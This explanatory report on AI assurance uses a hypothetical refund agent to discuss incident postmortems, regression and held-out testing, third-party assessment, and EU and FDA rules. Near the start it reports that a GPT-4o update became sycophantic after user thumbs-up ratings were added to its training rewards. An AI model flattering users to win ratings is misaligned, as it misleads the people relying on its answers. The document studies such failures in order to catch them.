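OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is plausible, but the account includes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

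Training had pushed the model towards replies that users would rate highly, and the A/B test also used thumbs-up ratings, so it measured the same thing. A shop that judged its refund agent by customer satisfaction would have the same problem, because customers would be happy with an agent that refunded everything.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability, even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement. In this case, testers' informal checks came closer to finding the problem than any of the measurements did, although such checks can't support a claimed failure rate.

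### Anthropic's three faults

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers because of faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) identifies three such faults.

| Fault | Began | What users saw | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers | 4 to 18 September |
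| A wrong setting on some servers disturbed the choice of words | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| New code exposed a compiler bug that could discard the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | A request that worked once and failed the next time | 4 to 12 September |

Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spreads traffic across servers sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Complaints also jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with the change. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so some users had persistent trouble while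 others noticed nothing.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and it normally tries changes on small groups first. It says the tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The effect may also have been too small to distinguish from chance variation in a benchmark score. Suppose a model normally answers 70% of 1,000 test questions correctly, and a fault halves its accuracy on 0.8% of them. Its expected score falls by 0.28 points, while chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.4 points. A benchmark that bypassed the live routing wouldn't have been exposed to the first fault.

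Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't reported, so engineers couldn't examine many of the failures they needed to reproduce. The rules are worth having, but a company has to plan in advance how it will investigate failures under them. The shop could, for instance, ask customers who complain for permission to read the whole conversation.

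The third fault can be traced to December 2024, when engineers found that the most likely word sometimes disappeared and added a workaround. In August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. Removing a workaround is therefore a change that needs testing.

Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service, the change most likely to catch a routing fault.

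A second episode followed anyway. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces complaints about the company's coding agent to three more changes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug had made the agent repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, and an instruction had told it to keep replies short. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of tests during the investigation, one showed a 3% drop. These faults were in the product built around the model, so tests designed for the server faults of 2025 probably had little chance of catching them.

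### From a failure to a new test

Suppose the shop's analysts find 12 wrong refunds in ten days for parcels that had in fact arrived. In each case the carrier had recorded "left with neighbour". They can turn this finding into better evidence in six steps:

1. Reproduce the failure. They replay one of the conversations 20 times, with the same version of the agent and a copy of the order records from that day. The agent pays the wrong refund in 6 of the 20.
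2. Find the cause. They change one thing at a time. When they replace the carrier's status with "delivered", the mistakes stop, so the customer's wording wasn't to blame.
3. Fix it. They have the software that fetches orders translate the status, which is more reliable than another line of instructions that the model may overlook.
4. Add a regression test. They store the conversation, the order record and the correct outcome, and rerun the test on every new version.
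5. Rerun the wider tests. The agent may now refuse customers whose neighbours never handed over the parcel.
6. Revise the claim. The shop's sums before release allowed for about 4.2 wrong refunds a day. Its tests contained no parcels left with neighbours, which added 1.2 a day, so the true total was about 5.4 and the claim was false.

The fourth step needs more than one run, because an agent that fails 30% of the time will pass a single run 70% of the time without any fix. It takes nine runs to bring the chance that an unfixed agent passes them all below 5%. If the agent had failed in only 1 of the 20 replays, it would take 59 runs.

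The first step, reproducing the failure, is often the hardest. Anthropic's compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had debugging tools on. In 2026, two unrelated internal experiments hid the bug that discarded reasoning, and engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers have.

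For the fifth step, the shop can run last month's conversations through the repaired agent, following the replay method OpenAI uses before releases. It should also apply the repair to any version still in development, or the failure may return with the next release, as the goblins did with GPT-5.5.

### Keeping some failures back

Once developers know about a failure, they can make the agent pass a regression test for it without making the agent much better. For example, they might add an instruction never to refund a parcel marked "left with neighbour". The agent would pass the test but make the same mistake when another carrier writes "left in porch".

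To detect this, analysts have to withhold some failures from the developers repairing the agent. Suppose they find 60 different failures and give the developers 40. The repaired agent passes all 40 tests it was tuned to, but only 12 of the 20 held-out tests. The held-out result is the better guide to how the agent will handle failures nobody has found yet.

Even the 12 needs to be compared with the old version's score on a second try, because many failures are intermittent and the old version would also pass some of the 20. If it passes 5, the repair has raised the score from 5 to 12, and with so few cases part of that gain may be luck.

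The shop also has to divide the failures by cause. If the developers get one "left with neighbour" conversation and the held-out set contains another, testing on the second adds little information. Held-out failures also become less useful over time, because developers learn something about them each time they see the results and adjust the agent. The shop can move old ones into the regression tests and replace them with failures found since the last repair.

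This is a practical response to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. Participants in the workshops run by Rao and colleagues named the law as a major challenge for monitoring. The GPT-4o update is a good example, since users' ratings were part of both the training and the test.

Developers can't repair failures that are held out for testing, because they don't know about them. The shop can accept that for a few £30 mistakes, but not for a failure that reveals customers' addresses. It should tell developers about every serious failure immediately and look for new test cases elsewhere.

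### Findings that change nothing

In many companies the process stops well before a regression test. Of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed between February and May 2025, 17 had trouble turning test results into improvements. A tester told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising. The team accepted this but couldn't tell from the comment whether to change the chatbot's instructions, its persona or the length of its replies.

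Sometimes nobody has agreed to act on the findings. One interviewee asked developers what they would do if their product scored 0.5 for "groundedness", meaning how well its answers are supported by the documents it retrieved. The best answer they gave was that they would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Another interviewee described findings that arrived so late that the team released the product anyway and promised to deal with them afterwards.

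The study recommends that teams write down, for each part of a system, the most likely failure, how they would detect it and what they could adjust. It also suggests that they keep a shared log of what they learn and change one thing at a time. These suggestions draw on related research and on teams that seemed to be coping, but the study didn't test whether they work. The study found most of its interviewees through professional networks, and they described their own practice, so the figure of 17 of 19 isn't an estimate for the whole industry.

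Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that 17 (63%) had little confidence that an update had improved their product, and two had none. Seven were highly confident, and the question didn't yet apply to one. Only three had structured test sets with automated testing, and seven had no explicit criteria for judging their product.

Of the 50 companies invited, 23 didn't answer, and the 27 that did were all connected with one start-up accelerator. Low confidence also doesn't mean that the updates made things worse, since a company with no reliable tests is right to be unsure. A confident company can still be wrong, as OpenAI was in April 2025.

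### When to test again

The shop can't repeat its 30,000 conversations after every edit, so it should use the recorded conditions that would invalidate its evidence to decide in advance how much to recheck after each kind of change.

| Change | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| A line in the agent's instructions | Rerun the regression tests, the held-out failures and a broad set of ordinary conversations |
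| A new model version | Rerun everything, and measure the guardrail again |
| A new tool or a higher refund limit | Test the access rights again and ask the red team for new attacks |
| A new returns policy | Correct the expected outcomes first, then rerun the tests |
| A new carrier or group of customers | Write new scenarios and update each type's share of real use |
| A new model in the monitor or grader | Measure its recall and false positive rate again |
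| A new kind of failure in live use | Follow the six steps, and check whether the claim still holds |

The first row is reasonable even for one line of text, given that Anthropic's instruction to keep replies short was only two sentences long. The company now runs a broad set of tests for every change to its coding agent's standing instructions and removes lines one at a time to see what each does. For changes that might make the agent less capable, it also plans longer trial periods and gradual releases.

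Small changes can add up, as they seem to have done in GPT-4o. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The shop could repeat its full test after, say, every ten minor changes or every three months, whichever comes first. Those numbers are arbitrary, but a fixed rule ensures that the system is fully tested even when each edit looks harmless.

A supplier's changes are harder to handle because the shop may not know about them. Participants in the NIST workshops had trouble keeping up with vendors' rapid releases. Pinterest uses a fixed version of its labelling model where it can, and checks every update against examples that experts have labelled. Dobi and colleagues call this non-negotiable because recall varied widely between individual models.

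Staying on a fixed model version wouldn't have protected Anthropic's customers in August 2025, because the model and its name stayed the same while the servers running it changed. The shop can watch for this by sending the same 200 test conversations through the live service every day. If each conversation were a single request, the first fault would have affected one or two of them in early August, too few to stand out, and about 32 in the worst hour. The shop should start each test as a new session where possible, because repeated requests may keep going to the same healthy server.

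If the daily test results get worse, the shop needs a fallback. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within about a day because it still had that version. A shop that rents its model should find out how long the supplier will keep the previous version available and, if that isn't long enough, have staff ready to handle refunds.

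## Independent assessment and legal duties

So far the shop itself has done nearly all the checking of its refund agent. An insurer or regulator who took no part still has to judge whether the shop did the checks and did them well.

### Developer, customer and third party

In first-party assurance, developers examine their own system. In second-party assurance, a customer examines what it is buying. In third-party assurance, an outsider examines the system on behalf of the people who have to rely on it. The shop is the customer for the language model it rents, but the developer of the agent it built on that model.

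*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) treats anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system as a third party. Read literally, this includes an employee in another department of the same company whose bonus depends on the system's launch.

The assessors with the best access to an AI system are usually the least independent. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports that internal teams can typically inspect the model and its training data, hired auditors get documents and controlled access, and outside researchers can only send inputs and read the outputs. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) rates self-assessment lowest for independence but notes that privileged access makes it thorough and that it leaves records outsiders can use later. The most independent assessors choose what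 to examine and how to describe their findings.

Few people think internal or independent assessment is enough on its own. NTIA, a US government agency, reported in 2024 that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones, but that self-assessment was unlikely to be sufficient. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, says outside assessments can't replace internal work. Its members have an interest in saying so, but an assessor who visits for two weeks can't monitor the refund agent every day.

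Customers are often in a weak position to assess AI products. techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* describes a March 2026 workshop where participants reported that buyers rarely request model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's uses and limits. Most procurement staff wouldn't know how to interpret one. Suppliers also switch on AI features in products already under contract, sometimes without the customer knowing. The shop is better placed than most buyers because it can test any model it is considering renting on its own refund conversations.

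### Getting access without losing independence

According to the UK government's 2025 roadmap, an assessor may need the system's requirements, its inputs and outputs, the model itself, and records of how the firm monitors and changes it. Firms hesitate to hand over trade secrets, and sharing too much can create a security risk. AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined have piloted one remedy, a secure environment in which assessors run their tests without taking the data away. For the refund agent, a working copy plus the order and payment records would probably be enough, since an assessor would learn little about returns from the model's internal parameters.

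Anthropic is trying to give outsiders much more access. In September 2026 it announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, whose staff will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. These embedded evaluators can watch a model during training and question the people who build it. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* reports that each firm committed at least $1 billion over five years.

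For now, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, so the evaluators have a reason not to upset their client. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation*, Anthropic wants state or pooled funding in the long run and acknowledges that the standards for access and reporting are not settled. METR's investigators at OpenAI were unpaid, which avoided that conflict of interest, but they had only six days.

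Companies that share their models voluntarily can also stop doing so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and it took 17 days for access to resume.

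### BSI's three assessments

The British Standards Institution (BSI), which publishes standards and sells assessments, launched three AI schemes on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes them:

- **Biometric systems.** BSI reviews the documents, quality management and, where relevant, the models and data behind high-risk systems such as remote identification. The review follows a procedure in the EU's AI Act, but BSI isn't yet a "notified body", an organisation designated to carry out the Act's formal assessments. Until it is, the scheme only helps firms prepare.
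- **Language-model applications.** BSI tests the finished product, including the firm's own data, prompts and guardrails.
- **Risk management.** BSI examines how well a firm identifies and controls the risks of a particular AI product, and awards a certificate and a mark.

The application test fits the refund agent best. It can measure whether answers are correct, relevant and free of toxic language. But the shop's claim is about payments, and an agent can write an accurate, polite reply while refunding the wrong order. The shop would have to ask whether BSI can check the payment records too.

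BSI, which sells AI validation, cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. The survey is evidence of demand for validation, but it doesn't show that validated tools fail less often.

### A framework that also grades access

Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, designed their framework to cover a system from the first idea to monitoring in use. The assessor works in four steps:

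1. Find the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users, and those whom the system affects.
2. Interview them, and collect the data, code, models and documents.
3. Grade each part of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for the process and for its outcome.
4. Give the whole system one of four grades and write a report with recommendations.

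The lowest of the four overall grades means that the assessor didn't get enough access to judge. The other three are for systems that fall short of baseline expectations, meet them, or follow best practice. Giving the lowest grade for insufficient access is a good idea because a firm that withheld its payment records would receive a poor grade instead of a report that omits payments without explanation.

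The early trials gave encouraging results for the interviews but little evidence about the rest of the framework. The researchers tried the framework on a tool for tagging business documents, which its owner had already decommissioned, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They interviewed four people about the tagging tool and learned that it came from pressure on the business to be seen doing something with AI. One of its designers said they were building something nobody had asked for. A user of the housing tool wanted to know what it did for people afterwards but had no way to find out.

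However, the researchers collected no data, performance records or documentation in either trial, so they never really tested the half of the framework that grades outcomes. They also interviewed six experts recruited through their own contacts and referrals. The experts saw a ten-minute presentation, and most found the framework sound, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accountancy firm with an assurance business.

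### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House released its Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary.

The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. The external auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*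 (2026).

The company decides what "operates as intended" means. Suppose the shop sets its guardrail to check only refunds above £20. An auditor could truthfully confirm that it operates as intended even though every wrong refund of £19 goes through. An audit of controls is useful only alongside a claim about results, such as the shop's limit of 1 wrong refund in 10,000 conversations.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who can do the work. The objection still looks sound, since Business Standard's *US AI accord* also finds no common auditor or test method in the accord. The companies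 plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, so some of this may change.

| Scheme | Stages it covers | How long a result holds |
|---|---|---|
| BSI, biometric systems | Mainly before release | No formal certificate yet |
| BSI, language-model applications | Performance when tested | No period reported |
| BSI, risk management | Any stage at which the firm manages risk | No period reported |
| Kim and colleagues' framework | All, from the first idea to monitoring | Until the next assessment, ideally after each stage |
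| White House accord | Training and deployment | The auditing clause sets no interval |

### A dated certificate or continuous assessment

A buyer can read a dated certificate in a minute and compare suppliers that hold one, and each supplier pays for one assessment instead of answering every customer separately. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (December 2026) makes a similar case for reusable evidence. Most operators of services such as energy, water and transport buy their AI, so sharing evidence could save them and their suppliers a lot of repeated work.

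Certification can be expensive and slow, however. The UK roadmap cites a survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. The survey found that certification took six months to a year on average, and that many firms opted out because of the cost. At that pace, a supplier that replaced its model every three months would have replaced it two to four times by the time the certificate arrived.

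A certificate can also cover too little. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the law appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

The UK government considered certifying the methods that assurance firms use, but judged the market too immature. Best practice is still emerging, and a certificate might suggest agreement where there is none. The government decided to start with the people who carry out the assessments. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, a consortium led by BCS is drawing up a code of ethics and a skills framework, and mapping what information assessors need. This groundwork is sensible but doesn't yet help the shop choose an assessor.

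The case for continuous assessment is that systems change. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to keep estimating the risk that a system in use is exceeding its limits, and techUK wants infrastructure operators to move from one-off assessments to ongoing monitoring.

Suppose a change at the model supplier raises wrong refunds from 5 a day to 50, and the shop's own monitoring misses it. The shop loses an extra £1,350 a day until an outside assessor notices. If the change is equally likely to happen at any time, an annual assessment would catch it after six months on average, when the shop has lost about £246,000. A quarterly assessment would catch it after about six and a half weeks on average, when the shop has lost about £62,000.

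More frequent assessment brings problems. If each assessment has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound agent, a shop assessed every month has a 46% chance of at least one false failure a year. Assessors who check often therefore need stricter tests, or error bounds that allow for repeated checking. They also need permanent access to customers' data. An assessor who is there all year will probably start suggesting fixes, and then have to assess whether their own advice worked.

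For the refund agent, a compromise looks better than either extreme. The certificate would name the version tested, lapse after any change on the shop's list of invalidation conditions, and require a retest every quarter even if nothing seemed to have changed. Desai describes a similar new American service that combines an accountant's examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

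### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act makes much of this work compulsory for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as biometric identification, hiring and credit scoring. Handling refunds isn't on the list, so these duties wouldn't apply to the shop even if it sold to customers in the EU. It would generally still have to tell those customers that they were dealing with an AI system.

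The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Biometric Update reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Four articles closely match the stages of assurance and apply to the provider, usually the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

| Article | Stage | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | All, starting before release | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and test against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
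| 12, logging | Operation | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| 72, post-market monitoring | Operation and afterwards | Follow a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs |
| 73, serious incidents | Afterwards | Report to the authorities within 15 days at most, or 10 for a death and 2 for some other cases |

The articles also connect the stages. Article 12 requires logs that help with the monitoring under Article 72, and Article 9 requires the provider to reassess risks using the results. A firm that tested a system thoroughly but stopped monitoring it after release would break the law.

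Article 73 covers only serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. A thousand wrong refunds of £30 would probably not qualify, even if the Act covered the agent. The provider has to find frequent small failures through its own monitoring.

For most uses in Annex III, the Act relies on first-party assurance, meaning that providers check their own compliance. Only some biometric systems need a notified body. A notified body's certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Four years is a very long time for an AI system, so the definition of "substantial" matters a great deal.

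### Approving changes before anyone makes them

If every significant change needs a new assessment, developers may put off improvements to avoid the paperwork. Since 2022, US law has reduced this problem for medical devices by allowing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a device together with a "predetermined change control plan", which specifies later changes that the maker can introduce without a new application.

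Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, a predetermined change control plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and state in advance which data will be used and how accurate the new version must be. The maker can release the retrained version under the plan only if it meets those criteria. Using the software to look for tumours would need a fresh application because that is a different purpose.

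The plan links testing before release to changes made afterwards, because the regulator reviews the tests planned for those changes along with the current product. The AI Act has a narrower version for systems that continue to learn in use. Under it, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it beforehand and the first assessment covered it.

The finance director could likewise agree in advance that the engineers can adopt the supplier's next model if it passes the regression tests and a new run of 30,000 independent conversations, and if the guardrail still blocks 90% of its wrong refunds. A tool for issuing gift vouchers would fall outside the agreement and need her approval.

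The method has two weaknesses. It works only for changes that can be described in advance, which rules out any that a supplier makes unannounced. The maker also runs the later tests itself, so after a single independent judgement, the assurance becomes first-party, under rules that an outsider approved. Monitoring after release therefore matters more under such a plan. In the UK, where a commission is reviewing the rules for AI in healthcare, techUK reports broad consensus in evidence from 761 responses that these systems will increasingly need continuous monitoring.

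### Questions for an assessor

At each stage, an assessor should ask to see the dated record behind the answer. Teams had changed in both of Kim's trials, and one person found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. For the refund agent, the questions and honest answers would be:

1. **Claim: what exactly does the shop claim, and who chose the limit?** Fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations ends in a refund outside policy, for one named version of the agent. The finance director chose the limit before any tests ran.
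2. **Testing: how much independent evidence is there, and what does the grader miss?** The 30,000 clean conversations support a limit of only about 1 in 730, because they came from 300 scripts and the grader misses a fifth of wrong refunds.
3. **Release: what result would have stopped it?** Two wrong refunds in one day, while the agent served 5% of customers.
4. **Operation: what can the shop block, and who reads the alerts?** The payment system rejects refunds above £50 unless a person approves them. Staff read the monitor's 55 or so flags a day.
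5. **Analysis: how does the shop find what its monitor missed?** Staff check 100 unflagged refunds a day, mostly risky ones, and find a missed mistake about every nine days.
6. **Change: what has happened since the tests?** Parcels left with neighbours made the claim false, and the engineers have since fixed the fault.

From these answers, an assessor could confirm the £50 limit but not the claim. If the repaired agent now pays 4.2 wrong refunds a day, the assessor would need about three weeks at full volume for even a 50% chance of showing that the rate is below 5, assuming staff find every wrong refund.
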